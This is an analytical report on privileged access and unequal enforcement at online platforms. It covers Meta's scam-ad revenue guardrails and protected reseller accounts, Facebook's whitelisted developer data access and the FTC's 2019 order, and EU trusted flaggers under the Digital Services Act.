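In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, according to a February document. Meta took in $90 billion in that half-year, so the limit was about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails," and noted that honest ads blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit. Stone told Reuters that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, which seems inconsistent with the manager's use of the word "guardrails."

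If Meta's 10% estimate still held, scams and other banned ads were bringing in about $9 billion every half-year, 67 times the $135 million limit. The team could still remove more than one bad ad in 67, because Meta sells its space by auction and another ad takes the place of a blocked one. If the blocked ad would have paid $10 and the next bidder pays $9, Meta loses only $1. At that rate, the team could remove $1.35 billion of bad ads before reaching the limit. Meta was also aiming to cut the share of revenue from banned ads from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, which would take far more than token enforcement. Even so, a revenue limit makes the team stop at a point unrelated to how much fraud remains.

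### How a protected account reaches a stranger

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. This business brought Meta $18.4 billion in 2024, about 11% of its revenue. Meta sells most of the ads through the 11 agencies, which it calls top-tier resellers. An ad for a fake investment could reach users in the following way:

1. Meta gives a top-tier agency special accounts and pays it a commission of about 10% on the ads it buys through them.
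2. The agency shares some of the accounts with a smaller, second-tier agency, which Meta allows.
3. The second-tier agency rents an account to a client who has never dealt with Meta or the top-tier agency.
4. The client places an ad, and Meta's software flags it. Meta often removes an ordinary advertiser's flagged ad at once, but an ad from a protected account stays up and waits for a human reviewer.
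5. If the reviewers are busy, the review may take days or never happen, and the ad goes on running.

Meta staff called this protection "mistake prevention" or "whitelisting". Preventing mistakes is a reasonable aim, since software misjudges some honest ads and some of Meta's biggest Chinese customers, such as the retailers Shein and Temu, are not the source of its fraud problem. But one employee wrote that the wait for a second review gave scammers enough time to "accomplish their objectives by gaining massive impressions".

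The larger flaw is that the protection applied to the account, not the company Meta had vetted. Meta chose the 11 agencies but often didn't know who their final clients were, and those clients got the same leniency, just as the strangers on resold accounts did in the earlier filter example. Yinolink, an official partner, even used the protection as a selling point, promising clients an "80% lower chance of suspension than other regular agents". Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study the Chinese market, reported that "purchasing accounts is trivially easy" and that Meta's own policies were encouraging corruption.

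### A reporter's test purchase

Jeff Horwitz, who wrote or co-wrote all four stories, tested the system in November 2025. He made a flimsy website for a cryptocurrency business and wrote ads offering a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Then he approached three second-tier agencies. Meta's public directory listed two of them, Bluefocus Agency in Vietnam and Green Orange in Hong Kong, as "trusted experts". The third, Uproas in Estonia, was not in the directory.

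All three agencies asked whether he planned to follow Meta's advertising rules. When he said no, they charged him a slightly higher commission. They set up accounts for him within hours for $30 or less each, paid in cryptocurrency. One account came through GatherOne, a top-tier reseller, and another through a unit of Cheetah Mobile, also a leading partner. The third carried the name of a company that Meta said was not an official partner.

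The ads started running within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. More than three dozen people wrote to ask about the investment, and Horwitz told them he was a reporter. Meta's AI tools had suggested improving his ads with lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

The test proves that someone who openly planned to break the rules could rent accounts from Meta's partners. It is weaker evidence that those accounts were protected. In an earlier trial without an agency, Horwitz saw Meta shut down a flagged ad immediately. But he did not report that Meta's software flagged the later ads, so they may have run only because the software missed them.

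Stone told Reuters that Meta bars its Chinese partners from working with agencies or advertisers outside China, and that the company would investigate. Shortly before the story appeared, Meta deleted the directory and put the programme under review.

### The crackdown and its reversal

Meta had already shown that it could reduce the problem. In 2023 it stopped approving new Chinese agencies because of the harm they caused, and it later set up an anti-fraud team for China. During the second half of 2024, the share of Meta's China revenue that came from banned ads fell from 19% to 9%, or from about $3.5 billion to $1.7 billion a year at 2024 revenue.

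Late that year Meta asked the team to pause its work. A document attributed the pause to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta then disbanded the team and began approving new agencies again. By mid-2025 banned ads had climbed back to about 16% of China revenue, or roughly $2.9 billion a year.

Reuters connected the rebound with the newly approved agencies, but unless they grew extremely fast, most of the increase came from agencies and advertisers that Meta already worked with. Meta found that half of the new agencies' advertising, which was running at $240 million a year, broke its rules, and it froze approvals again in late 2024. That half, $120 million, is less than 1% of Meta's China revenue, while the share of banned ads rose by seven percentage points. The end of the special team's work is a more likely cause, although the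 timing alone does not prove it.

In February 2025 managers gave up the goal of making Chinese ads as clean as those from the rest of the world. They decided only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China.

### The May 2025 sample

After violations rose again in the spring, Meta staff examined a sample of Chinese ads. They found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of violating ads in the previous month. More than 75% of the spending came from accounts with partner protection.

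One employee asked whether Meta would punish the partners that controlled these accounts. Another answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only a small group of accounts that ran almost nothing but banned ads. These brought in $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total from violating ads, but the team wanted to make sure colleagues in charge of ad growth would not object. Staff expected the advertisers to move to other accounts and the revenue to return. Stone told Reuters that the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

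The sample's 75% figure does not prove that protection attracts fraud. According to *Meta's Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads*, a report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, nearly all of Meta's Chinese ads go through the 11 agencies. If protected accounts carried at least 75% of Chinese advertising, they broke the rules no more often than other accounts did. It is more telling that staff said they had traced violations to protected partners, who escaped punishment because of the money they brought in.

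Meta had data on this problem, unlike with cross-check's penalties. But the people who measured it sought guidance from the ad sales staff before acting, and better data would not have changed that.

This is unequal enforcement, but it falls short of capture by Carpenter and Moss's test. Reuters did not report that any agency had pressed Meta for lenient treatment, and Meta had its own reasons to protect the revenue. The documents on Meta's dealings with governments come closer to describing capture. In July 2025 a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that "skillful negotiations" had persuaded Hong Kong to relax rules that would have required identity checks on financial advertisers. The lobbyist was describing their own success, however, and Hong Kong's regulators said that the officials involved had no power to impose such checks.

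### Meta's objections and the limits of the leak

Meta's main objection is that the leaked documents "present a selective view". Its statement, quoted in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, said they cover its efforts to measure the problem but leave out much of what it did in response. Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but would not give it. He also denied that Meta acts against scams only when regulators force it to.

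On China, Stone said that the special team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its disbanding. He said Zuckerberg told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China, and managers dropped the goal for Chinese ads so that staff could focus on the most serious harms worldwide. This may be true, since Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg did, but a redoubled effort that included China is hard to reconcile with the rise from 9% to 16%.

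Meta also said that over 18 months it had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners, usually before anyone saw them. It said it had cut commissions for partners with too many violations and had dropped some agencies. Lazarus adds that Meta found more than 99% of the violating reseller accounts proactively. User reports of scam ads fell by more than half.

None of these figures measures how much fraud Meta missed. The 99% covers only accounts that somebody caught, and 46 million is hard to interpret without the total number of ads. Fewer reports could mean fewer scams or that users had given up reporting them. Staff estimated in 2023 that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

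Leaked documents are good evidence of what employees knew, proposed and told one another, but they are less reliable on final decisions and typical conditions. Sources and reporters choose what to leak and quote, and one employee's "no" is not necessarily company policy. The May sample also came from a period when violations were unusually high, so an ordinary month might look better. But the documents came from several sources and from departments with different interests, including finance, legal, lobbying and safety. In its replies, Meta disputed their meaning but not their authenticity.

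Outsiders had no good way to check. Japanese regulators looked for scams in Meta's Ad Library, where anyone can search the ads on its platforms. In 2024 Meta staff worked out which search terms were popular in Japan, ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. They wrote that they wanted to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that this wasn't misleading, because the ads also disappeared from Meta's platforms. The deleted ads did disappear, but a regulator who searched for those terms would still have got too favourable a picture of the ads that remained.

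### What has happened since

In January 2026, two months after Horwitz rented an account from GatherOne, the company won four awards at Meta's summit for advertising agencies in Hong Kong. In July, the Tech Transparency Project connected GatherOne to more than 7,600 ads for "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn photographs of women into sexual images. Meta had removed many of the ads, but at least two dozen Facebook pages linked to GatherOne kept advertising afterwards. GatherOne said it had stopped accepting new accounts for such services.

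In September, Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) identified more than 300 such ads and traced several to top-tier resellers, including GIMC, which the Chinese government controls. Meta removed about 150 ads within hours of hearing from the group. These findings show that resellers were still placing seriously illegal ads, but they do not show that Meta was still leaving resellers' flagged ads up during review. The July investigation could not determine whether Meta had removed GatherOne's ads during their planned run or after it.

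Meta's other efforts in 2026 have focused on scammers themselves. In September it announced action against 3.7 million scammer accounts with help from the Singapore police, according to Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026).

In May Santa Clara County, in California, sued Meta, accusing it of letting middlemen sell accounts that were protected against enforcement (Miami Herald, *California county sues Meta over scam ads*). Meta replied that the suit relied on reporting that distorted its motives. In October Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scams. It wants the company to give up its profits from the ads and the court to appoint a monitor (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). Both cases draw on the Reuters stories, so they do not yet independently confirm what Reuters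 reported, but they could if the courts order Meta to hand over fuller records.

Meta has done better against private plaintiffs. A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams on Facebook, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. The judge held that federal securities law barred the claims and did not decide whether Meta was too lenient with its partners.

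The biggest financial threat comes from Europe. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by failing to protect users from scam ads. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to an Associated Press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). The Commission's announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), does not mention the resellers, but one of its suggested remedies, verifying who is behind each ad, would directly address the problem of unknown clients.

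Meta considered verifying all advertisers but decided against it. Staff estimated it would cost about $2 billion to set up and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. Taiwan made verification compulsory, and its digital ministry says stricter rules cut investment scam ads by 96%, according to a Reuters story reprinted by Carrier Management. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, the immediate drop in scam ads was at most 29%. Meta's systems also showed the blocked ads to people in other countries instead, so verification in one market partly moves the fraud elsewhere.

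If the Commission confirms its finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $9.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. In November 2024, Meta staff calculated that the scam ads with the highest legal risk earned $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement over them would cost. The maximum fine would equal about 17 months of that income.

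## Facebook's data-access exceptions for selected developers

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, had an older set of exemptions for companies that built apps on its platform. In 2014 it announced that apps could no longer collect information about their users' friends, then privately let selected companies continue. The apps got this information through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software request data or services from another's. Most businesses also use AI models through APIs, so this is the platform case closest to AI access.

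The evidence comes mainly from internal Facebook emails and a US government lawsuit. The DCMS Committee, the UK House of Commons committee that covered digital policy, published the emails in December 2018. In July 2019 the US government sued Facebook on behalf of its consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) sets out the allegations, which no court tested because Facebook settled.

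### What apps could read about their users' friends

Suppose Ben installed a quiz app in 2013 and accepted its permission screen. The developer could then collect information about Ben and also about his friend Ana, who had never heard of the quiz, including her birthday, photos, relationship status, work history, check-ins and dozens of other details. Facebook could pass these on even if Ana had restricted her profile to friends. To prevent this, she had to change a separate setting called "Apps others use", which very few people did.

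The FTC had already objected to this, and in a 2012 settlement it barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much control users had over their information. The settlement also required a privacy programme that an outside assessor would examine every two years. Four months after the settlement took effect, Facebook removed from its privacy page a warning that friends could share a user's information with apps.

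Facebook did little to check who was collecting the data. Developers ticked a box to accept its rules, and software confirmed that each app linked to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not review the policies. In a September 2013 audit, Facebook found that one app had made more than 450 million requests in 30 days, about 33 per monthly user, and an employee wrote, "I was surprised to find out that we are giving out a lot."

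By then Facebook had decided to end the practice. At its developer conference on 30 April 2014, it told the public that everyone would have to choose for themselves whether to share their data with an app. It did not tell users that existing apps could keep collecting friends' data for another year. On 30 April 2015, it closed the old version of the interface to most developers.

### Who kept access, and for how long

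The US Department of Justice alleged that more than two dozen developers kept access to friends' data after the deadline, some for months and others for years. It did not name them, but they included gaming, retail and technology companies, dating apps and other social media services. Depending on the developer, the data included photos, religion and relationship status. Facebook did not tell users about this continued access.

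Facebook had given Congress a different count in June 2018. According to SC Magazine, it said that 61 developers had received a one-time extension beyond May 2015. The accessibility app Serotek got eight months, and the others got less than six. Nextgov's *Facebook Tells Congress It Shared User Data with More Companies* (2018) named AOL, the delivery company UPS and the dating app Hinge among the 61. Talking Biz News reported that Facebook also disclosed data-sharing partnerships with 52 firms, including device makers. Facebook had ended 38 of these partnerships by mid-2018.

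The largest figure comes from the emails, which show that Facebook was managing 5,200 "whitelisted" apps (apps with some form of special access) in November 2013. That was 17 months before the deadline, so the figure indicates how common special access had become but doesn't measure how many apps escaped the cut-off.

| Number | What it counts | How long access lasted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
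| 5,200 apps | Apps with any special access in November 2013 | Unknown | DCMS Committee |
| 61 developers | Extensions that Facebook reported to Congress | Under six months, with one exception of eight | SC Magazine |
| More than two dozen developers | Developers that kept friends' data after April 2015 | Months for some, years for others | US Department of Justice |
| 52 firms | Separate partnerships, including device makers | 38 had ended by mid-2018, and a few were to continue | Talking Biz News |

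The groups may overlap, but without the names in the complaint nobody outside can say by how much.

The committee said that whitelisted companies kept "full access to friends data", but its best-known examples show narrower access. Netflix wrote in February 2015 that it would be whitelisted "for getting all friends", and Facebook told the taxi app Lyft that it had access to mutual friends. Facebook offered Airbnb an interface for ranking results by social connections, subject to a further agreement. Facebook's *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018) distinguished a list of friends, with names and profile pictures, from the friends' private information. That distinction is fair for these three companies, but it does not cover the developers in the complaint, some of which could read about friends' religion and relationships.

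### Who approved the exceptions

Whitelisted companies were supposed to sign a standard addendum that let Facebook grant extra access "in its sole discretion" and end it at any time. This power did not oblige anyone to consider whether access should end. In September 2013 an employee wrote that Facebook still needed to build experience in reviewing the access it had granted and deciding whether to "keep/kill/contract" it.

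The Royal Bank of Canada's request shows how loose the process could be. In August 2013 the bank wanted to keep an interface for sending messages, which would be much less useful if it could not reach friends who did not have the app. A colleague asked Sachin Monga, the employee handling the request, whether the bank had signed the addendum, who had approved its access and whether an advertising budget was tied to it. Monga answered that the bank had not signed, adding, "Should they have? I didn't know about this", and that "Doug" had approved the access. He expected the bank to run one of the biggest campaigns ever in Canada for Facebook's new mobile ads.

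Facebook had an internal group for approving whitelist requests, and the colleague asked to see its decision. But Facebook had granted access before completing the paperwork. Columbia Journalism Review quotes an internal instruction that certain competitors needed "Mark level sign-off" for any use beyond what Facebook had specified.

In 2018 Facebook began investigating possible misuse of the data developers had obtained from it, but according to the US Department of Justice it could not establish where most of the data had gone or how developers had used it. It also could not take back data that a developer had already copied, whereas an AI provider can stop a developer's further use of a model by closing the account.

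### Advertising, a trademark and competitors

The most direct evidence on advertising is an email of 18 September 2013 from Konstantinos Papamiltiadis, who worked with developers at Facebook, about slides for an internal talk the next day. According to the email, apps that did not buy Facebook's mobile ads would lose certain permissions, and the rest would have to spend "$250k a year to maintain access to the data".

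The Justice Department's complaint described the same threshold a little differently. It said Facebook considered asking apps that spent more than $250,000 to confirm that they needed the data, while cutting off apps that spent less. Under that plan, a developer spending $240,000 would lose access, while one spending $260,000 with the same need would be asked to confirm it. The threshold, which had nothing to do with privacy in either account, looks like a price in the email and like a way to buy the chance to justify keeping access in the complaint.

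The committee overstated the evidence when it concluded that by autumn 2013 the link between spending and access was "set in stone". The email contained talking points, and the complaint alleged only that Facebook considered the threshold at one point. But the department also alleged that Facebook considered developers' financial value many times, including when it prepared the 2014 changes.

Mark Zuckerberg's emails show that he considered charging for data access. In October 2012 he suggested that developers pay perhaps $0.10 per user each year to read data, which they could pay off by buying ads. Six weeks later he favoured free access to friends who used the same app, as long as developers let users share their content back to Facebook. This supports Facebook's claim that it rejected a charge, but Zuckerberg still wanted content in return, because sharing on other apps was "not good for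 us unless people also share back to Facebook".

Facebook sometimes wanted something else from a partner, such as a trademark. In March 2015 it was negotiating with Tinder over the name "Moments", which Tinder had rights to. Papamiltiadis reminded Tinder that Facebook had developed two new interfaces to keep Tinder's app working under the new rules, and said these were worth far more than the trademark. Facebook launched a photo app called Moments that June. One of Tinder's people also sat on an advisory board for Facebook's platform, where he could have influenced the rules, though the emails do not show that he did.

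Other companies asked for favours directly. According to IT Pro's *Published Facebook documents expose data sharing agreements, Android firmware exploits*, the dating company Badoo cited its profitability when it argued for a place on the whitelist. The evidence on cross-check and on Meta's advertising agencies included no pressure of this kind. Such pressure would count as capture only if it changed Facebook's decision, and Facebook might have made the same decision anyway because it had its own interest in the revenue.

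Facebook executives were blunter in emails about competitors. On the day Twitter launched its video app Vine in January 2013, one executive proposed cutting off its access to data on users' friends. "Yup, go for it," Zuckerberg replied. A later exchange was about sorting more than 40,000 apps, partly by whether they competed with Facebook. In it, the executive Sam Lessin wanted to remove access for every lifestyle app "because we are ultimately competitive with all of them". Facebook responded that many platforms restrict apps that copy their main functions, but it dropped its own restriction when the emails came out.

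### Facebook's reply

Facebook said that the emails were "cherrypicked". They came from a lawsuit by Six4Three, a developer that had lost access to friends' data in 2015 and wanted it back. The committee obtained them by ordering Six4Three's founder to hand them over during a trip to London, although a California court had sealed them. It then published about 250 pages, so both Six4Three and a committee critical of Facebook had chosen what the public saw.

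Facebook also said that the extensions were short and kept apps from breaking while developers updated them. It added that companies often test new features with a few partners, and that it never ended up requiring developers to buy ads. All of this is plausible for many of the 61 companies. A bank or delivery firm, for example, could reasonably need a few more months to rebuild its app.

The complaint mostly supports the critics on how long access lasted and whether money mattered. It is only one side's case, but the FTC could demand documents from Facebook and did not have to rely on Six4Three's selection. The complaint supports Facebook on one important point, since it does not allege that Facebook adopted a general price for data. The committee therefore went further than the regulators when it claimed that "data transfer for value" was Facebook's business model.

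Testing was one of Facebook's innocent explanations for whitelists, but it also produced the clearest example of access outlasting its original purpose. A test normally ends with a decision to release the feature or drop it. According to the complaint, Facebook gave a few developers access to friends' data as a test and left it on until June 2018, more than three years after the public deadline.

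The department also found that Facebook enforced its rules unequally, considering a developer's financial value when deciding how severely and how quickly to act on violations. Facebook did not disclose this to the outside assessor examining its privacy programme. Meta later did something similar when it limited how much revenue its fraud team could cost the company.

### What the 2019 order required

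Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about a month's revenue at its 2018 rate, and to accept a stricter order, which took effect in April 2020. The FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* sets out its main rules for developers of outside apps and websites:

- Every year, each developer must certify that it follows Facebook's terms and state why it needs each type of data.
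- Facebook must cut off any type of data whose use the developer does not certify. A developer that skips the certification loses all access unless it puts this right within 30 days at most.
- Facebook must monitor developers through manual reviews and automated scans, and test their compliance at least once every 12 months.
- Penalties may depend only on the violation, the developer's malicious conduct or past violations, and the law.

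The rule on penalties addresses the favouritism described in the complaint by barring Facebook from considering a developer's advertising budget. Annual certification deals with forgotten access, because developers who don't certify lose their access. It still relies on developers to describe their own use honestly, so the monitoring matters.

The order also required Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers to certify compliance every quarter and every year, according to the FTC (2019). A new privacy committee of the board would oversee the programme. Facebook could choose its outside assessor, but government staff had to approve the choice.

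The order did not abolish special access. Facebook went on offering "Partner APIs" to individual companies through a separate approval process.

### How well it worked

The new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, delivered its first report in July 2021. Protiviti found the main elements of an effective programme in place but wrote that "substantial additional work" was necessary. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reported that the released version was too heavily redacted for anyone to judge from it whether Facebook was complying.

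In May 2023 the FTC proposed tightening the order again in its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*. The FTC considered the problems with Facebook's oversight of developers especially significant because they involved the same areas that had led to the 2019 case. The public version redacts the descriptions of those problems, so outsiders can read the FTC's conclusion but not most of the evidence for it.

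One publicly documented failure involves Facebook's 2018 promise to cut off an app's access to the data of anyone who had not used the app for 90 days. Apps request data with an access token, a digital key tied to a particular user, and Facebook's software checked whether the token's owner had been active. If Ana stopped playing a game for 90 days, the game could no longer use her token. But if Ben still played, the game could use his token to request information that Ana had once let it see, because the software did not check whether her permission had expired.

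The gap lasted from April 2018 until mid-2020 and affected 17.4 million people. For most of them, apps requested only details that rarely change, such as a birthday, but for 1.6 million, apps also requested data such as photos, likes or friend lists. About 1,300 apps received data in the last 13 months of that period. Facebook's engineers had built the cut-off in about three weeks, fitting in what one of them called two years' worth of changes, and had not tested whether it covered users' friends.

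Facebook found the mistake itself and told the FTC within two weeks. Most of the leak happened before the new order took effect, so it is weak evidence that the order failed. It more strongly suggests that access can continue even when a company has an expiry rule in both its policy and its software.

Meta called the FTC's 2023 proposal a "political stunt" and promised to fight it, according to JD Supra (2023). As of January 2025, the latest step in the public record of the case was a decision on whether the FTC had the power to change the order (FTC, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of*, 2025).

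## Trusted flaggers under European law

Facebook and Meta made the arrangements described above privately, and outsiders learned about them mainly from leaks and lawsuits. The European Union grants privileged status through public law. Article 22 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets national regulators approve organisations as trusted flaggers and requires online platforms to give priority to these organisations' reports of illegal content.

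Trusted flaggers' reports get faster attention, but the law doesn't exempt the flaggers from any rules. Their own posts have no special protection, and the platform still decides whether the content they report is illegal. Cross-check protected people suspected of breaking the rules, whereas trusted flagger status helps the accuser. If a flagger is wrong and the platform believes it, the person who posted the content is harmed.

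### What happens to a report

Suppose a consumer group with the status finds a dangerous toy on an online marketplace.

1. The group sends a notice through the reporting system that the DSA requires platforms to offer everyone. It gives the link, its own name, its reasons for thinking the listing illegal and a statement of good faith.
2. The marketplace moves the notice ahead of ordinary ones and must decide on it "without undue delay". The law sets no deadline in hours or days.
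3. The marketplace checks whether the listing is illegal, then removes it or leaves it up.
4. If the listing comes down, the seller can complain to the marketplace, go to an out-of-court dispute body or sue.
5. The group counts the notice and its outcome in a public annual report.

This priority delays other users' notices very little. Trusted flaggers send only about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive, according to the consumer organisation Euroconsumers (2026). If a platform's reviewers work around the clock and every notice takes equally long, trusted flaggers' notices take up less than a minute and a half of each day. Expert notices may well take longer, but even if they took ten times as long, they would delay everyone else by about a quarter of an hour. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, wanted regulators to limit the number of trusted flaggers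 so that priority would keep its value, but this is not a pressing concern at present volumes.

### Gaining and losing the status

Under Article 22, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, an applicant for trusted flagger status must have particular expertise in finding and reporting illegal content, be independent of every online platform, and work diligently, accurately and objectively. Applicants apply to the regulator in their own country, and its approval counts throughout the EU. Because regulators choose the trusted flaggers, platforms cannot use the status to favour a big advertiser.

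The European Commission has to publish the names of trusted flaggers in a register, whereas Meta did not disclose its cross-check lists or the criteria for them. Some regulators disclose more than the names. When Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), approved the country's central bank as a flagger of financial scams, it published a summary of the evidence it had assessed.

The conditions leave regulators a lot of room. van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Article 22 Digital Services Act*, notes that applicants generally prove their objectivity by showing a record of successful notices. But platforms have little reason to argue with an expert, so a high success rate may partly reflect deference. Not every regulator insists on a record anyway. Italy's accepted an applicant that had never sent notices to platforms directly, according to BDK Advokati's *What can we learn from "trusted flaggers"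 decisions?*

A flagger can lose its status for poor work. If a platform has evidence that a flagger has sent a "significant number" of inaccurate, imprecise or poorly supported notices, the platform must pass that evidence to the regulator that approved the flagger. If the regulator sees good reason to investigate, it suspends the flagger's status until the investigation ends. The regulator can also investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint from someone else. If it finds that the flagger no longer meets the conditions, it must revoke the status after giving the flagger a chance to respond.

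The law does not define what number is significant. A fixed count would disadvantage large senders, as with Meta's advertisers, but an error rate alone can hide substantial harm. An anti-piracy firm that gets 1% of 100,000 notices wrong makes 1,000 false accusations, while a hotline that gets 10% of 100 wrong makes only 10. A regulator would need to consider both the number of errors and the error rate.

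In late April 2026, the Commission's register listed no trusted flaggers whose status had been suspended or revoked. The flaggers may have been accurate, but most had held the status for less than a year, and the platforms best placed to notice errors have little to gain from reporting them.

Article 22 also sets no expiry date for trusted flagger status. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, rights groups and others, warned the Commission that "dormant or repurposed entities" could keep their access long after the reason for it had gone. It wants flaggers linked to governments to reapply every two years. Ireland already limits the status to three years, according to Telecompaper's *Irish regulator awards Trusted Flagger status to three groups*, so a time limit is evidently workable.

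### Who the flaggers are

Van de Kerkhof counted 16 trusted flaggers in January 2025. By 6 November 2026 there were 90, in 22 of the EU's 27 member states, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). They include child protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, consumer organisations and anti-piracy firms. A few are public bodies, such as the financial supervisors of Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal.

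The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists each flagger's country and field. In late April 2026 it listed 71 flaggers, including ten in Italy and eight each in Austria and France. Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Poland and Spain had none. Intellectual property, child protection, illegal speech and scams each had about a third of the flaggers. Many flaggers worked in more than one field.

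Coverage was much patchier in July 2025, when about half the member states had no trusted flagger, according to Euronews' *Web content checkers still missing from half of EU member states* (2025). The gaps matter less than they might because a flagger approved in Austria can report content to any platform the article covers. But staff at an Austrian hotline are unlikely to know Polish slang or Spanish consumer law.

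Hungary's only trusted flagger in April was the Internet Hotline, a service of the media authority NMHH, and the register lists NMHH itself as the regulator that awarded the status. The hotline may be very good at protecting children online, and NMHH's *The Internet Hotline has been operating as a trusted flagger under DSA* (2025) credits the status with closer cooperation from Meta, Google, TikTok and others. But if the hotline's notices turned out to be unreliable, NMHH would have to investigate its own staff.

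### What flaggers get for their trouble

The best evidence on daily practice is in *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026). They interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers in late 2025, when there were about 50, and concluded that the status makes platforms act faster and more often. This conclusion rests on the flaggers' own accounts, as nobody had measured the effect. At a workshop, the flaggers could not agree on whether to time a platform's response from when they sent a notice or from when the platform confirmed receipt.

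Being a trusted flagger takes a lot of work and is unpaid. One organisation spent more than 200 hours on its application. Meta's reporting system accepted only 20 links at a time, so a flagger with 600 links had to file 30 reports instead of sending an email, as it once had. Another platform allowed ten links at a time through an access page that closed after an hour. One participant knew of organisations that had not applied because there was no compensation.

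These costs probably affect who applies. A firm that removes pirated films for paying clients can treat the application as a business expense, while a small charity has to take the hours from its other work. EDRi (2023), a network of digital rights groups, wanted regulators to refuse copyright holders because of the industry's history of false claims. According to the German internet industry association eco (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines instead advise regulators to look especially closely at applicants that have commercial interests and no public-interest mission. This milder approach seems sensible because counterfeits and pirated films are often easy to recognise as illegal, and a firm that reports them accurately is useful whatever its motives.

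The annual reports suggest that platforms do not always answer priority notices promptly. The German consumer federation vzbv found that some platforms had answered its notices late, inadequately or not at all. One product that stayed online was a children's toy banned from sale in the EU, according to heise online's *Digital Services Act* (2026). The federation has filed a complaint with the German regulator accusing Google of breaking the DSA. The complaint gives only the federation's side, but a flagger with a legal right to priority can at least take such a dispute to a regulator.

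Outsiders cannot easily check such accounts against the platforms' own data. Platforms have to send their reasons for removing content to a public EU database, which also records whether a trusted flagger reported it. One flagger that Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed had sent dozens of notices but found perhaps fewer than ten in the database. Participants suspected that platforms were recording the removals as breaches of their own terms of service. If so, the database understates how much illegal content flaggers find and how much influence they have.

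### The charge of censorship

Germany's Federal Network Agency approved its first trusted flagger in October 2024. It chose REspect!, a reporting office for online hate run by a youth foundation in Baden-Württemberg. The agency's president, Klaus Müller, announced that illegal content, hate and fake news could now be removed very quickly. Since hateful and false statements are often legal in Germany, critics accused the state of appointing censors. The agency then clarified that it had meant only illegal material.

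The critics were wrong about the law, because REspect! cannot remove content or order a platform to do so. Their stronger point is that a platform may remove whatever a notice identifies without checking it, because review takes time and the platform trusts the sender or fears the regulator behind it. EFF and ARTICLE 19, two free-expression groups, asked the Commission to acknowledge this risk in its guidelines (*Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19*, 2026).

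Van de Kerkhof collected the evidence on whether this happens, all of it from before Article 22 took effect. Under an earlier German law, platforms removed 18% of the content that official complaints bodies reported and 14% of what individuals reported. The difference is small, and experts ought to be right more often. Facebook did not comply when the Dutch interior ministry reported election disinformation, though the sample had only five requests. The evidence on copyright is more worrying. A 2017 study found that platforms removed much more of what copyright holders reported through privileged channels, often without much review. The danger seems greatest where companies report in bulk, and smaller for the political speech that the German argument was about.

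People whose posts come down can appeal, which they often could not do under the older voluntary schemes. But van de Kerkhof found three weaknesses in this protection:

- The DSA does not require a platform to tell users that a trusted flagger reported them, so they cannot know whom to hold to account.
- If an appeal shows that a post was legal, the platform can still keep it down for breaching its terms of service. The flagger's mistake then never counts as an overturned decision.
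- A post can be illegal in one country and legal in the next. A Hungarian flagger could report an advertisement with LGBT content, which a 2021 Hungarian law restricts, and a careless platform might remove it across the EU.

The Commission has been slow to settle such questions. In March 2025 an official expected guidelines by the end of that year, Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Trusted flagger guidance under EU Digital Services Act to be ready*. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026) did not appear until 29 May 2026, and the final version was still pending in mid-November. The draft would address the first weakness by recommending that platforms tell users when they acted on a trusted flagger's notice. It also says that giving these notices priority does not excuse a platform from assessing each one properly. The guidelines will not be binding,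 however.

### When the flagger is part of the state

In October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should monitor public social media posts and apply to become a trusted flagger. It would mainly target people smuggling and other border crime, but also content related to disinformation. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order a platform to remove content or hand over information about users.

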